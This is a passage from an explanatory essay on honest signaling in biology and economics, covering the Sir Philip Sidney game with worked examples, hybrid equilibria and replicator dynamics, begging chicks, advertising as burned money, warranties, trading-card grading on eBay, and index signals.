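In 1982, Malte Andersson similarly shortened or lengthened the tails of male widowbirds. The males with lengthened tails attracted more females. Számadó and colleagues argue that the experiment shows that large signals are beneficial investments and contradicts the handicap principle. But Zahavi and Grafen would also have expected this result, because a handicap that won no mates would not evolve. The experiment shows that females prefer long tails, but not whether a long tail shortens a male's life, or shortens a weak male's life more than a strong one's.

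Several studies of begging chicks and displaying bowerbirds suggest that honest signals have low costs, which counts against Zahavi's claim that they have to be costly. Researchers who failed to find a cost have often suggested that some other cost might still be found. Számadó and colleagues reply that such costs would be irrelevant to honesty. For the same reason, measuring a low equilibrium cost doesn't test Grafen's condition. To test it, researchers would have to give strong and weak males the same enlarged ornament and compare what each gains in matings with what he loses in survival. Számadó and colleagues acknowledge some support for such differences in added cost, citing a 2001 paper by Janne Kotiaho.

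## The Sir Philip Sidney game: signaling between relatives

When a chick begs for and gets more food than it needs, its parent may raise fewer of the chick's brothers and sisters. These siblings share many of the chick's genes, so taking the extra food can hurt its own genetic interests. Biologists account for this with inclusive fitness, which adds a fraction of a relative's survival to the animal's own. That fraction is the relatedness *k*, which is one half between parent and offspring and between full siblings.

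In 1991, Maynard Smith used this idea in a game about two relatives and one drink of water. He named the game after Sir Philip Sidney, an Elizabethan poet and soldier. The University of Maryland lecture slide *Sir Philip Sydney Game* describes a wounded officer who has to choose between keeping his last water and giving it to a wounded soldier who begs for it.

The donor has the water but does not know how badly the recipient needs it. The recipient, who does know, can send a signal before the donor decides whether to give the water away. In Maynard Smith's version, a thirsty recipient who gets no water is certain to die. Kane and Zollman (2015), in *An Evolutionary Comparison of the Handicap Principle and Hybrid Equilibrium Theories*, use a more general version that subtracts every cost from a chance of survival that starts at 1. The example below uses their version and assumes that the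 donor and recipient are full siblings and that a quarter of recipients are in need.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| *d* | Survival the donor loses by giving the water away | 0.35 |
| *a* | Survival a needy recipient gains from the water | 0.80 |
| *b* | Survival a healthy recipient gains from the water | 0.60 |
| *k* | Relatedness | 0.50 |
| *c* | Survival a recipient loses by signaling | Varies |

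### What honesty costs

Giving the water away costs the donor 0.35. In return, the donor's inclusive fitness rises by half of what the recipient gains, which is 0.40 if the recipient is needy and 0.30 if not. The donor therefore wants to help only a needy sibling. In general, this requires

*kb* < *d* < *ka*

A needy recipient gains 0.80 from the water and a healthy one gains 0.60, but each also loses half of the donor's 0.35, or 0.175. The net gain is 0.625 for a needy recipient and 0.425 for a healthy one, so both want the water. The siblings disagree only about the healthy recipient. With these values of *k* and *d*, they disagree whenever the water is worth more than 0.175 (*kd*) but less than 0.70 (*d*/*k*) to the recipient. This range narrows as relatedness rises, and identical twins, for whom *k* is 1, would never disagree.

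If the donor gives water only to those who signal, signals are honest when a needy recipient finds the signal worth its cost and a healthy one does not:

*b* − *kd* < *c* < *a* − *kd*

In the example, the signal's cost must be between 0.425 and 0.625 for signaling to be honest. At 0.425, a healthy recipient is indifferent between signaling and staying silent, so this is the lowest cost that can keep signaling honest. The signal costs both types the same, as the trade association's gold seal did, but it can still separate them because being believed is worth more to a needy recipient, just as it was worth more to a lathe owner who expected later orders.

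Only the healthy recipient must face a cost of at least 0.425. The needy one bears it too because the signal cost in the game is the same for everyone. If begging were harder for well-fed chicks than for hungry ones, hungry chicks could beg at a lower cost or even at no cost, in line with the general solution for equilibrium costs that Számadó and colleagues derived.

Honest signals also need no cost if *b* is at most *kd*. If the water is worth only 0.10 to a healthy recipient, the sibling's reduced survival would count as a loss of 0.175 to that recipient, so a false request would leave it worse off even if asking cost nothing. The siblings now agree that the water should go to a needy recipient but not a healthy one, so they can rely on cheap talk.

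With more than two levels of need, free requests can carry information even if some interests conflict. Suppose the water is worth 0.80 to 40 percent of recipients, 0.60 to 20 percent and 0.10 to the remaining 40 percent. The last group does not ask. Among those who do, the water is worth 0.73 on average, just above the 0.70 at which giving benefits the donor, so the donor gives to anyone who asks. The donor would rather refuse the middle group but cannot tell its members from the neediest. Kane and Zollman call this partial pooling and credit a 1998 paper by Carl Bergstrom and Michael Lachmann with finding it in a version of the Sidney game.

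### When silence would be better

In 1997, Bergstrom and Lachmann asked whether the benefits of honest signaling between relatives outweigh its costs. According to Quanta Magazine's 2013 summary, they found that the signal has to be so costly that both sender and receiver would be better off if it had never evolved. Kane and Zollman say more cautiously that this happens in some cases.

Without a signal, the donor has to treat all recipients alike, and giving is worthwhile only if the water is worth more than 0.70 to the average recipient. If a quarter of recipients are needy, the average is 0.65 and the donor keeps the water. If more than half are needy, the average exceeds 0.70 and the donor always gives. The table compares these outcomes with honest signaling at a signal cost of 0.425, the lowest cost that keeps signaling honest.

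| Recipients in need | Outcome | Donor's inclusive fitness | Recipient's inclusive fitness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | No signals, donor keeps the water | 1.175 | 0.850 |
| 25% | Honest signals | 1.134 | 0.900 |
| 60% | No signals, donor gives the water | 1.150 | 1.325 |
| 60% | Honest signals | 1.043 | 0.900 |

When a quarter of recipients are needy, honest signaling helps the recipient and harms the donor. Giving water to a needy sibling raises the donor's inclusive fitness by 0.05. But the signal lowers the sibling's fitness by 0.425, which lowers the donor's inclusive fitness by half that amount, 0.2125. The donor would therefore be better off if siblings could not signal.

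When 60 percent of recipients are needy, both donor and recipient are better off without signals. The donor would then give water to everyone, so signals only help the donor withhold water from the healthy. Recipients lose much more, because the needy have to send a costly signal to get water they would have received anyway, and the healthy get none.

Neither sibling gains by abandoning the signaling alone. Once a needy sibling has signaled, the donor does better by giving it water, and a needy sibling that didn't signal would get none. Wasteful schooling persists in Spence's model for much the same reason.

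But signaling isn't always too costly. If a quarter of recipients are needy, the donor gains from honest signals that cost less than 0.10 (*a* − *d*/*k*). The lowest cost that keeps signals honest is below 0.10 when the water is worth less than 0.275 to a healthy recipient. At *b* = 0.20, a signal costing 0.025 is enough, and both siblings do better than without signaling. The loss from signaling is greatest when healthy recipients want the water almost as much as needy ones do.

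### Bluffing some of the time

Now suppose that the signal costs only 0.10. Complete honesty is impossible, because a healthy recipient would gladly pay 0.10 to be sure of the water. Yet signals can still convey something. In a hybrid equilibrium, some healthy recipients bluff and the donor answers only some requests. Three calculations give the proportions when a quarter of recipients are needy:

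1. The donor must gain equally from answering a request and ignoring it. Otherwise all donors would answer, which would encourage every healthy recipient to bluff, or none would, and nobody would ask. The water must therefore be worth 0.70 on average to those who ask, halfway between 0.80 and 0.60, so half of them must be needy.
2. The needy are a quarter of all recipients and always ask, so bluffers must make up another quarter. This is one third of healthy recipients.
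3. A healthy recipient must gain equally from bluffing and staying silent. A bluff costs 0.10 and brings 0.425 if it works, so it has to work 0.10/0.425 of the time. The donor therefore answers about 24 percent of requests.

A needy recipient gains 0.625 from a successful request. At this rate of success, the average gain per request is 0.147, which is more than the cost of asking, so needy recipients always ask.

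The signal is informative but unreliable. Half of the recipients who ask are needy, compared with a quarter of all recipients, and those who stay silent are never needy. Kane and Zollman describe the equilibrium as a population of both honest and deceptive individuals, so no animal has to choose at random.

The proportions don't respond to costs as one might expect. If the signal cost 0.20 instead of 0.10, one third of healthy recipients would still bluff, but donors would answer 47 percent of requests. A cheaper signal therefore leads to more refusals, not more lies. The share of bluffers depends on how many recipients are needy and on what the donor gains or loses by helping each type:

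share of healthy recipients who bluff = *p*(*ka* − *d*) / [(1 − *p*)(*d* − *kb*)]

where *p* is the share of needy recipients. As *p* approaches one half, bluffing spreads to all healthy recipients. Above one half, this hybrid equilibrium disappears because donors would answer requests even if everyone made them.

In the example, the donor's inclusive fitness is 1.150 and the recipient's is 0.862. The donor does better than with costly honest signals but worse than when no one signals (1.175). Donors gain nothing from the information, since they would do equally well by ignoring every request, and their inclusive fitness falls by half of what their siblings lose by signaling. Recipients do slightly better on average than when no one signals, but only the needy ones gain.

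### Which state evolution reaches

An equilibrium can be stable even if a population would seldom reach it. Huttegger and Zollman point out in *Methodology in Biological Game Theory* that the usual calculations show that a population at equilibrium can resist invasion by other strategies, but not that the equilibrium is likely to evolve.

Suppose nobody signals and hardly any donors would respond to a signal. A needy recipient who starts asking bears the cost immediately, but benefits only after meeting a donor who responds. In the example, asking at a cost of 0.425 is worthwhile only if at least 68 percent of donors already respond. At a cost of 0.10, the threshold is 16 percent. Low-cost signals are therefore much easier to establish, although costly signals can remain honest once established.

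Biologists study the path to equilibrium with replicator dynamics, equations in which strategies that do better than average become more common and the rest become rarer. A state's basin of attraction is the set of starting populations that lead to it. In 2010, Simon Huttegger and Kevin Zollman applied these equations to the Sidney game, with donors and recipients as two separate populations. According to Kane and Zollman, Huttegger and Zollman found that both honest signaling and silence were stable, but that evolution was more likely to lead to silence for some values of the costs and benefits.

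Huttegger and Zollman's 2010 analysis also found that populations could reach the hybrid equilibrium from many starting points, and more often than they reached honest signaling in comparable games. Near that equilibrium, populations tend to move in cycles:

- When few healthy recipients bluff, requests are trustworthy, and donors who answer them become more common.
- Once more than 24 percent of donors answer, bluffing pays, and bluffers become more common.
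- When more than a third of healthy recipients bluff, answering no longer pays, and donors who answer become rarer.
- With fewer donors answering, bluffing stops paying, and bluffers become rarer until requests are trustworthy again.

The percentages come from the example with a signal cost of 0.10. If these strategies are the only ones present, the populations circle the equilibrium without settling there. If other strategies, such as never asking, are present in small numbers, they die out and the cycle continues.

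In *Between cheap and costly signals*, Bergstrom, Zollman and Huttegger (2013) argued that partial honesty of this kind is at least as plausible as traditional costly signaling. Kane and Zollman report that the hybrid equilibrium is not limited to relatives and exists in several games where sender and receiver have partly conflicting interests. Quanta Magazine illustrates the equilibrium with peacocks and writes that the 2013 model solves the problem raised by Bergstrom and Lachmann. The model does explain how a population could begin to signal, but it doesn't remove the loss, since the donor in the example would still be better off if no one signaled.

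Kane and Zollman tested how general the 2010 results are. They drew 1,000 sets of costs and benefits at random, keeping only games in which honest signaling was an equilibrium, and started each game from 1,000 random populations. After 10,000 generations, honest signaling had seldom evolved. Its basin of attraction was extremely small in almost half of the games, and it evolved most often when the signal cost little more than the minimum. They repeated the simulation with less costly signals and found that the hybrid equilibrium evolved much more often. It was most likely at low costs but became rare when the cost was close to zero, because donors then rarely respond to the signal.

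These two sets of simulations used different games, so Kane and Zollman also gave recipients a choice between two signals, one costlier than the other. The costlier signal could support complete honesty, while the other could support only a hybrid equilibrium. The hybrid equilibrium was the more likely result in the vast majority of these games. Complete honesty was more likely only when the costlier signal had quite a low cost and the other had almost none.

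The simulations used random numbers between 0 and 1, not measurements of real animals, so they don't show how common partial honesty is in nature. They also leave out mutation and chance. Huttegger and Zollman found in a similar game that mutation makes the hybrid equilibrium more important. Chance may matter too, since David Catteeuw and two colleagues found that honest signaling was less stable in small populations. The simulations also treat donors and recipients as separate populations, which is a simplification because every parent was once a chick and so has been in the recipient's role.

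Similar results hold for Spence's model of education. Wagner, in *The Dynamics of Costly Signaling*, applied replicator dynamics to the model and found that separating equilibria were unlikely to emerge, while partly informative mixtures played an important role. The intuitive criterion favors separation because it assumes an employer who reasons about unexpected choices, whereas under replicator dynamics successful strategies spread without any such reasoning.

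### Learning agents that stopped asking

In *Maynard Smith revisited*, Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi (2025) had pairs of software agents learn the Sidney game by trial and error. Each pair played 500 rounds, and each agent adjusted its choices according to the inclusive fitness they produced. Recipients could stay silent or send a weak or a strong signal. In 1,000 runs for each of three sets of values, recipients most often learned not to signal, and donors learned either to keep the water or to give it regardless. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi conclude that the game provides no incentive for honest signaling.

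That conclusion is too strong. The recipient's state never changed within a run, so signals could not convey any information about it. Even if it had changed, the chosen values would have made signals useless. With one set of values, giving the water away lowered the donor's inclusive fitness even if the recipient was thirsty, and with the other two, giving it away raised the donor's inclusive fitness even if the recipient was not. No donor therefore had a reason to distinguish thirsty recipients from healthy ones, and honest signaling in Maynard Smith's game is possible only when donors have such a reason.

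Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi's argument for the result also compares signaling with silence while holding the donor's action fixed. Any costly signal then looks like a loss, since it can benefit the recipient only by changing what the donor does. But they are right that Maynard Smith's original analysis overlooked an equilibrium in which recipients never signal and donors always give. In the table, this equilibrium leaves both siblings better off when 60 percent of recipients are needy.

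### Partial honesty in the laboratory

The hybrid equilibrium predicts that people will communicate somewhat even if signals are not costly enough to deter lying. Hannah Rubin and three colleagues tested this with human players in *Communication Without the Cooperative Principle* (Rubin, Bruner et al., 2015). The title refers to the philosopher Paul Grice's idea that speakers and listeners cooperate to be understood, and the experiment examined what happens when they don't.

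Senders and receivers in the main treatment had partly conflicting interests, and signals cost too little to align them. A control group played a game in which interests were aligned, so complete honesty would serve both sides. Rubin and colleagues found that players with conflicting interests learned to communicate using partly informative signals, as theory predicts. The journal version, *Communication without common interest* (2020), reaches the same conclusion.

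Számadó and colleagues object that this comparison does not show why the signals were informative. The two treatments differed in whether interests were aligned, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of the signal's cost from the effect of the trade-offs senders faced. Players may also have disliked lying, as the students in Budapest perhaps did. That alone would make signals partly informative without a hybrid equilibrium.

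A sharper test would change only the cost of the signal. In the worked example, doubling the cost from 0.10 to 0.20 should double the share of requests that receivers grant and leave the share of bluffers unchanged. There is no reason to expect that pattern if players simply have a general dislike of lying. Human players would find the pattern hard to reach, however, because each side has to adjust its behavior until the other side is indifferent, and indifferent players lose nothing by changing what they do.

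Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi cite an experiment with blue jays in which honesty persisted when signals were costly and disappeared when they were low-cost. This result fits the rule that a low-cost signal cannot support complete honesty, but it gives less support to the idea that partial honesty should replace it.

### Begging chicks

Nestlings call, stretch and open their beaks wide when a parent arrives with food. If this begging is a costly signal of hunger, it should use a lot of energy or attract predators. The evidence is mixed. Kane and Zollman report that some studies failed to find a significant cost, including J. P. McCarty's 1996 study of the energy cost of begging and D. Haskell's 1999 study of predation and begging calls in wood warblers. They cite S. M. Leech and M. L. Leonard's 1997 study, also on predation, as finding a high cost.

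Low begging costs would count against the costly honest equilibrium in the Sidney game, but several explanations would remain. Chicks might be partly honest, as in the hybrid equilibrium. They might be fully honest because extra food is worth less to a well-fed chick than the harm to its parent. Or begging might cost hungry chicks little, while exaggeration would cost well-fed chicks a lot. Measuring the energy that honest chicks spend cannot distinguish these possibilities.

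Observing which chicks beg would help more. Kane and Zollman cite the 2013 paper's warning that a hybrid equilibrium can look like an honest one with errors unless researchers use suitable statistical tests. The worked example suggests that random errors should make some hungry chicks stay silent and some well-fed ones beg, whereas in the hybrid equilibrium every hungry chick begs and so do some well-fed ones. Parents should also differ in how readily they respond to the same begging.

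The models of hybrid equilibria allow only a few distinct states and signals, but a chick's hunger and begging both vary by degree. Kane and Zollman say that little is known about whether such equilibria exist when need and signals vary continuously. They think the simpler models fit mating better, because a female either accepts a male or does not, while a parent can divide its food among several chicks.

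Parents may also feed chicks that do not beg. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi describe a model by Miguel Rodríguez-Gironés and colleagues with an equilibrium in which parents provide the best amount of food without any begging. Real chicks do beg, so that equilibrium cannot describe them, but researchers can use it as a baseline for judging whether begging helps the family. They would have to compare the growth and survival of parents and young with and without begging, and work out what parents would do if their chicks stopped begging permanently.

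## Advertising, burned money and warranties

In the Sidney game, a signal that costs every recipient the same can still be honest, because the water is worth more to a needy recipient. Some economists explain expensive advertising in the same way. Milgrom and Roberts (1986), in *Price and Advertising Signals of Product Quality*, begin with Diet Coke's launch commercial, which showed a packed concert hall and highly paid celebrities but gave almost no information about the drink. Ford advertised its 1984 Ranger by dropping the truck out of airplanes.

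The maker of a bad drink could have filmed the same concert hall, so viewers learned only that the company had spent a lot of money. Economists call such spending burned money, since in theory the company could achieve the same effect by burning the cash in public.

### What an empty advertisement can tell buyers

In *Advertising as Information*, Nelson (1974) distinguishes search qualities, which buyers can judge before they pay, from experience qualities, which they discover only afterwards. The style of a dress is a search quality, and the taste of canned tuna is an experience quality. A misleading advertisement for a dress gains the seller little, because shoppers will see the dress before they buy it. A tuna company is freer to exaggerate the taste, because shoppers can't check the claim until after they buy.

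Buyers can usually trust an advertisement to tell them what a product is for. The maker of a stomach remedy has no reason to sell it as a cure for athlete's foot, since buyers who tried it for that would not buy it again. But the maker would call it the most soothing remedy even if it were the least soothing. Nelson concludes that the useful information in such an advertisement, beyond the product's purpose, is that the brand advertises.

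Nelson gives several reasons why an advertised brand is likely to be a better buy. Companies that can offer more for the money gain most from expanding, so they advertise more and charge less for what they offer. Advertising also reminds people of a brand's name, which helps most when its customers want to buy it again. Finally, companies advertise where they expect to find loyal customers, so a reader who keeps seeing a brand is more likely than most people to enjoy it. Nelson's example is an expensive, unusual soup advertised in the *New Yorker* and Campbell's soup advertised in *Good Housekeeping*.

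Nelson offered three issues of *Life* magazine from March 1972 as evidence that bestselling brands are better value. In them, six brands claimed to be the largest of their kind, and none advertised a lower rank. This suggests that companies expect size to impress buyers, but it does not suggest that larger brands are better value.

### Why repeat sales matter

Suppose two companies each launch a drink, and only one of the drinks is good. Either company earns $2,000 from first purchases if buyers believe its drink is good, but only the good drink brings them back, which earns its maker another $3,000. Convincing buyers is therefore worth $5,000 to the good company and $2,000 to the bad one, so any visible spending between these amounts lets buyers tell the two apart. If the good company spends $2,100 on a commercial, it keeps $2,900, whereas the bad company would lose $100 by doing the same.

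This is the logic of Milgrom and Roberts's model. According to the summary in *A Dynamic Model of Brand Choice* (Erdem, Keane and Sun, 2008), advertising generates first sales, which earn more in the long run for a producer whose customers return. The commercial works like the flat fee paid by the lathe owner who expected further orders.

Without repeat sales, being believed is worth $2,000 to both companies, so any amount that one would spend to be believed, the other would spend too. For the same reason, an expensive sign outside a restaurant that serves only passing tourists is not evidence that the food is good.

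The later $3,000 must also depend on the advertising. In 1984, Kihlstrom and Riordan compared two models that differ on this point. In one, every high-quality firm eventually earns a good reputation whether it advertises or not. The good drink company would then get its $3,000 anyway, and the commercial would bring it only the first $2,000. They found that advertising can signal quality in this model only if quality requires specialized investments that raise fixed costs but not the cost of each additional unit. If each unit cost more to make, a first sale would be worth less to the good company than to the bad one.

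In their other model, firms that don't advertise never become known for quality, so the whole $5,000 depends on advertising. Advertising may then signal quality even if bad products are somewhat cheaper to make.

The signal fails if bad products are much cheaper to make. *Can High Prices Ensure Product Quality* describes the "fly-by-night" firms in a 1978 model by Richard Schmalensee. These firms could enter a market, advertise, sell for one period and leave. If poor ingredients save the bad drink company $3,500, being believed is worth $5,500 to it, so it can outspend the good company. For burned money to show quality, the profit from repeat sales must exceed what a company saves by making a bad product.

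A good company may also go out of business before its customers return. If it has an even chance of surviving, the later sales are worth only $1,500 on average, and it will spend at most $3,500 on the signal. Lai and Ng (2023), in *Does Competition Increase Advertising?*, added this risk to Milgrom and Roberts's model and found two opposing effects, so advertising can rise or fall.

### Low and high introductory prices

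A dollar spent on advertising costs a good company and an imitator the same amount. A change in price can cost the imitator more than it costs the good company, which makes it a cheaper way than advertising for the good company to signal its quality.

Suppose both drinks cost the same to make, and the first $2,000 comes from 100 buyers who each bring a profit of $20. If the drink is good, all 100 return and bring another $30 each. The good company could launch its drink at cost, and an imitator would gain nothing by doing the same. The low price attracts 50 more buyers, 20 of whom later return and pay full price. The good company then earns $30 from each of 120 returning customers, or $3,600. If it had charged full price from the start and burned $2,000 on a commercial, it would have kept $3,000. Both the discount and the commercial use up the profit on first sales, but the discount also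 attracts new customers, who are profitable only if they return.

A high price can signal quality when the good product costs more to make. Suppose a good pair of shoes costs $60 to make and a bad pair $20. If buyers believe the shoes are good, 100 people will buy them at $100 but only 25 at $140. A company known for bad shoes can earn $3,000 by selling them cheaply.

| Signal | Good company's profit | Bad company's profit if it copies |
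|---|---|---|
| Price of $100, no advertising | $4,000 | $8,000 |
| Price of $100, $5,000 of advertising | −$1,000 | $3,000 |
| Price of $140, no advertising | $2,000 | $3,000 |

The advertising and the higher price both remove the bad company's reason to copy, but only the higher price leaves the good company with a profit. At $100, each lost sale would cost the bad company $80 and the good one only $40, so the good company can better afford to sell less. The higher price works even if nobody buys a second pair.

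With repeat sales, a high price also hurts the good company by turning away people who would have come back. In Milgrom and Roberts's model, the company may then do best to combine a high price with advertising. It should raise its price as long as this hurts an imitator more than itself. Once a further increase would hurt both equally, it may as well burn money on advertising. If the good product costs no more to make than the bad one, the company in the model does best to set a low price and burn no money.

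The model also implies that advertising should stop after the launch, since buyers then know from experience whether they like the product. Yet companies advertise drinks that almost everyone has tried. Horstmann and MacDonald (1994), in *When Is Advertising a Signal of Product Quality?*, suggest one reason. In their model, if a single purchase is an unreliable guide to quality, neither price nor advertising signals the quality of a new product. Advertising can signal the quality of an established product, but buyers remain partly uncertain.

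### When a company can lower its quality later

A company that makes good shoes can later switch to lower-quality ones. Klein and Leffler (1981) argue in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance* that a higher price can prevent this, because it gives the company future profits to lose.

With the same shoes, a company that secretly switches saves $40 a pair once, and then loses its customers for good. If each customer buys one pair per period and the interest rate is 10 percent per period, a profit of $4 per period is worth $40 today. The price must therefore be at least $64. In general,

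*P* ≥ *c*(good) + *r*[*c*(good) − *c*(bad)]

where *P* is the price, *c* is the cost of making each kind and *r* is the interest rate.

Klein and Leffler argue that companies compete for customers by spending money on assets such as a brand name, which become worthless if they cheat, rather than by cutting this price until the extra profit disappears. A new shoe company might spend about $40 per customer on advertising and need years of honest sales to recover it. The advertising is a sunk cost, so the company is deterred from cheating by the future sales it would lose if it cheated. According to *Can High Prices Ensure Product Quality*, Klein and Leffler also hold that visible spending can show buyers how large a company's profit margin is when they don't know its costs.

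### Does advertising track quality?

Caves and Greene (1996), in *Brands' quality levels, prices, and advertising outlays*, studied nearly 200 products that the American magazine *Consumer Reports* had tested. For each product, they compared the brands' ranking by quality with their ranking by advertising spending, and generally found no correlation. The exceptions were innovative products and products that buyers judge by both inspection and experience. Caves and Greene think that better brands in these categories have more features to advertise, and buyers can check the claims. Such ads inform buyers directly and are credible without burned money.

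A 1983 study of 178 running shoes by Robert Archibald and two colleagues supports the same conclusion. Advertising tracked quality more closely after the magazine *Runner's World* published its ratings, but burned money should be most useful before then, when buyers have little other evidence of quality. The makers of highly rated shoes may simply have wanted people to hear about the ratings.

In 1988, Gerard Tellis and Claes Fornell found that, in a sample of 749 consumer businesses, those with better products advertised more, especially late in a product's life. But the businesses rated their own quality, which makes the result less convincing. The timing fits Horstmann and MacDonald's model better than the idea that companies burn money to launch good products.

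These results count against the simple rule that the most advertised brand is the best. They are weaker evidence against Milgrom and Roberts's model, in which a good company can signal with its price alone. To test that model properly, a researcher would need to know each company's production costs and how many of its customers return, and check whether companies burn money where the model predicts they will.

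Buyers seem to draw conclusions from advertising budgets. In experiments by Amna Kirmani and others, people who thought a company had spent more on advertising expected a better product, up to a point. When the spending looked excessive, they suspected that the company was desperate.

### How a warranty separates sellers

Nobody can prove that a drink tastes dull, but the owner of a washing machine can show that it won't start. The seller can therefore promise to pay if it breaks down. Suppose good machines fail 5 percent of the time and bad ones 40 percent, and buyers pay $20 more for a machine they believe is good. If the seller promises to pay *F* on failure, the promise separates the sellers when

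0.05*F* < 20 < 0.40*F*

so *F* must be between $50 and $400. At $50, the good seller expects to pay $2.50 per machine. The bad seller would expect to pay $20, which uses up the entire gain from being believed, and anything above $50 makes copying a loss.

To impose the same $20 on an imitator by burning money, the good seller would have to burn $20 as well.

| | $20 of burned money | $50 promised on failure |
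|---|---|---|
| Good seller's expected cost per machine | $20.00 | $2.50 |
| Bad seller's expected cost per machine | $20.00 | $20.00 |
| Separates sellers who have no repeat business | No | Yes |
| Who receives the money | Television stations, actors, agencies | Buyers whose machines failed |

The warranty costs the good seller an eighth as much because its machines fail an eighth as often. More generally, to deter an imitator, the good seller must expect to pay at least the price premium multiplied by its own failure rate and divided by the bad seller's.

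Even the $2.50 is not wasted, since it goes to buyers. They may be willing to pay for it in advance, which would raise the premium from $20 to $20 + 0.05*F*. An imitator would collect the higher premium too, so the promise would have to exceed about $57 to deter imitation. But the higher price would cover the good seller's expected payouts.

This $57 also fully compensates the buyer for a failure. If buyers pay $20 to reduce the chance of failure by 35 percentage points, a failure must cost them about $57. In a 1981 analysis of warranties, the economist Sanford Grossman showed how full compensation can solve the buyer's problem. A fully compensated buyer is equally well off whether or not the machine works, and so no longer needs to know how reliable it is.

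### What can go wrong with a warranty

As with the deposit on the lathe, buyers must be able to prove a failure. If they can prove only half of all failures, the promised payment must double to $100. The good seller still expects to pay $2.50, so the warranty doesn't necessarily cost more when some failures can't be proved. But if no one can verify any failures, no promised payment is large enough to make the warranty work.

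A warranty also signals quality only if making a claim is worth the trouble. If it takes $60 worth of time and postage to claim $50, nobody will do it, so the warranty costs bad sellers as little as good ones. A public commitment by a government or a company has the same weakness if nobody can enforce it.

A seller who plans to close before the machines break down can promise any warranty payment, because it will never have to pay. A deposit held by a third party, of the kind a software agent might post, prevents this but ties up the honest seller's money.

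Finally, buyers have to look after the product. Suppose the warranty makes them so careless that good machines fail 15 percent of the time and bad ones 45 percent. A promise to pay about $44 per failure is then enough to deter the bad seller, but the good seller expects to pay $6.67 per machine instead of $2.50. If the payment is larger than the buyer's loss, some buyers may break their machines on purpose.

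A longer warranty therefore doesn't have to mean a more reliable product. A seller who promises repairs instead of cash may have cheap spare parts. If each repair costs $40, a machine that fails 40 percent of the time costs its seller only $16 on average, less than the $20 premium. The legal scholar George Priest compared the terms of American consumer warranties in 1981 and thought that signaling explained them poorly. He argued that a warranty makes the seller responsible for losses that the seller can prevent or insure more cheaply, and leaves the rest to the buyer. But Joshua Wiener reported in 1985 that warranties were a fairly accurate guide to the reliability of cars and appliances.

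### Reputation as collateral

Kido and Ohtsubo (2026), in *Reputation and institutional certification as complementary trust mechanisms*, compared a contingent cost with an up-front fee in a single market. They collected 960,029 fixed-price eBay listings for Pokémon trading cards from June to December 2025. A card's value depends on its condition, which buyers can't check from a listing. In about 4 percent of listings, the seller had paid a grading company to inspect the card. In 33 percent, the seller only described the card's condition in words such as "near mint", and in the rest the seller made no claim about it.

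A seller can call a trading card "near mint" for free, but a false claim can bring bad feedback, which hurts most if the seller has a good reputation to lose. In Kido and Ohtsubo's model, the claim is credible when a lie would lose the seller more in future business than it gains on the sale. Suppose 30 percent of cards are in good condition and worth *V*, and the rest are worthless. A card with no description then sells for 0.3*V*. If buyers believe a false claim, the price rises to *V*, so the seller gains 0.7*V*. If bad feedback would cost the seller $70 in future business, lying loses money whenever *V* is less than $100. A seller with $140 to lose would be credible for cards worth up to $200.

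Above the limit, some owners of bad cards bluff and buyers discount the claim. If grading costs $21, the seller with $70 at stake is better off paying for it when a good card is worth more than $130.

The listings fit this pattern. Sellers were more likely to use paid grading for expensive cards, and among sellers with better reputations, grading became more common than free descriptions only at a higher price. Among cards sold with a seller's description, a one-point higher reputation score was associated with a price about 8 percent higher relative to the market. Among cards sold with paid grading, it was associated with a price about 7 percent lower, although the model predicts no difference. Kido and Ohtsubo suggest that well-regarded sellers accept lower margins on graded cards to sell more of them.

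Nobody inspected the cards that sellers had described themselves, so the data do not show how many descriptions were true. The study also compares different sellers at one time, and those with good reputations may differ in other ways that let them charge more, such as better photographs or faster delivery.

In the model, paid grading is credible because the fee pays for an inspection that a bad card cannot pass. Without the inspection, the fee would work no better than the gold seal for lathes.

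## Signals that cannot be faked and claims that can be checked

A biological index is a signal that an animal cannot fake, much as a bad card cannot pass a grading company's inspection. Heavier spiders shake their webs harder at rivals, so a light spider cannot appear heavy. Larger red deer stags tend to have longer necks, which give them deeper roars, so a rival can judge a stag's size without fighting him.

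In *Honest signalling made simple*, Chisausky, Bergstrom and colleagues point out that a deep roar is only indirectly linked to fighting ability. A stag with an unusually long neck for his body could sound stronger than he is. They think this is rare because such a neck would harm him more than the deception would help. They count a signal as a true index only if it directly displays the quality that interests the receiver. A difficult dance proves that a bird is agile, but not that it is good at finding food, since an agile bird may have poor eyesight.

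### Between impossible and expensive

Huttegger, Bruner and Zollman (2015), in *The Handicap Principle Is an Artifact*, argue that the sharp distinction between indices and fakable signals comes from the popular models, not from nature. Without it, they write, cost is only one of several things that prevent deception, and probably not the most important.

The test cut on the lathe can illustrate this. Suppose the owner of a worn lathe can pack the spindle with shims for $700, and the lathe then makes a clean cut one time in ten. Being believed is worth $6,000, so the trick brings in $600 on average and isn't worth trying. If it always worked, the owner would do it at any cost below $6,000. In general, faking fails to pay when

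*s* × *B* < *C*

where *s* is the chance that the fake succeeds, *B* is the gain from being believed and *C* is the cost of trying. A perfect index has an *s* of 0, and the fakable signals of the usual models have an *s* of 1. Many real signals probably lie in between. A researcher who measured only the $700 could not tell whether it was enough to keep the signal honest.

Chisausky and colleagues agree that the distinction is unclear, but they explain most supposed indices by the cost of cheating. Számadó and colleagues say that nobody has tested the supposed physical limits, and that it is hard to tell an animal that cannot fake a signal from one that would lose by doing so. They add that a physical limit needs an explanation too, since natural selection might have loosened it. Biernaskie, Grafen and Perry, in *The evolution of index signals to avoid the cost of dishonesty*, discuss evidence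 that the same growth mechanism links signal size to an animal's quality in many species. They doubt that this evidence, which seems to support indices, counts against costly signaling.

### When exaggeration has a price

The long outer tail feathers of male barn swallows are an intermediate case. According to Chisausky and colleagues, better males fly best with longer feathers, and each male flies worse if his feathers are shorter or longer than his best length. Real feathers are longer than this. An extra millimeter beyond the best length barely impairs flight, so males gain by growing slightly longer feathers if females prefer them. Females can still identify the better males because those males also have longer feathers.

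Lying can have a similar cost, which grows with the distance from the truth. Kartik points out in *On Cheap Talk and Burned Money* that a cost of lying, unlike burned money, depends on the sender's type. Claiming "this is a 9" costs nothing if it is true and a lot if the truth is 3.

Suppose sellers rate their goods from 0 to 10, and buyers pay $100 for each point of quality they believe in. Exaggerating by *e* points costs a seller $25 × *e*² in guilt, effort or risk. Sellers gain by exaggerating more until *e* reaches 2, so nearly all of them add about 2 points, and buyers subtract 2 points in response. Each seller bears a cost of $100 without deceiving anyone. A seller who told the truth would save that $100 but receive $200 less for the goods, because buyers would still subtract 2 points.

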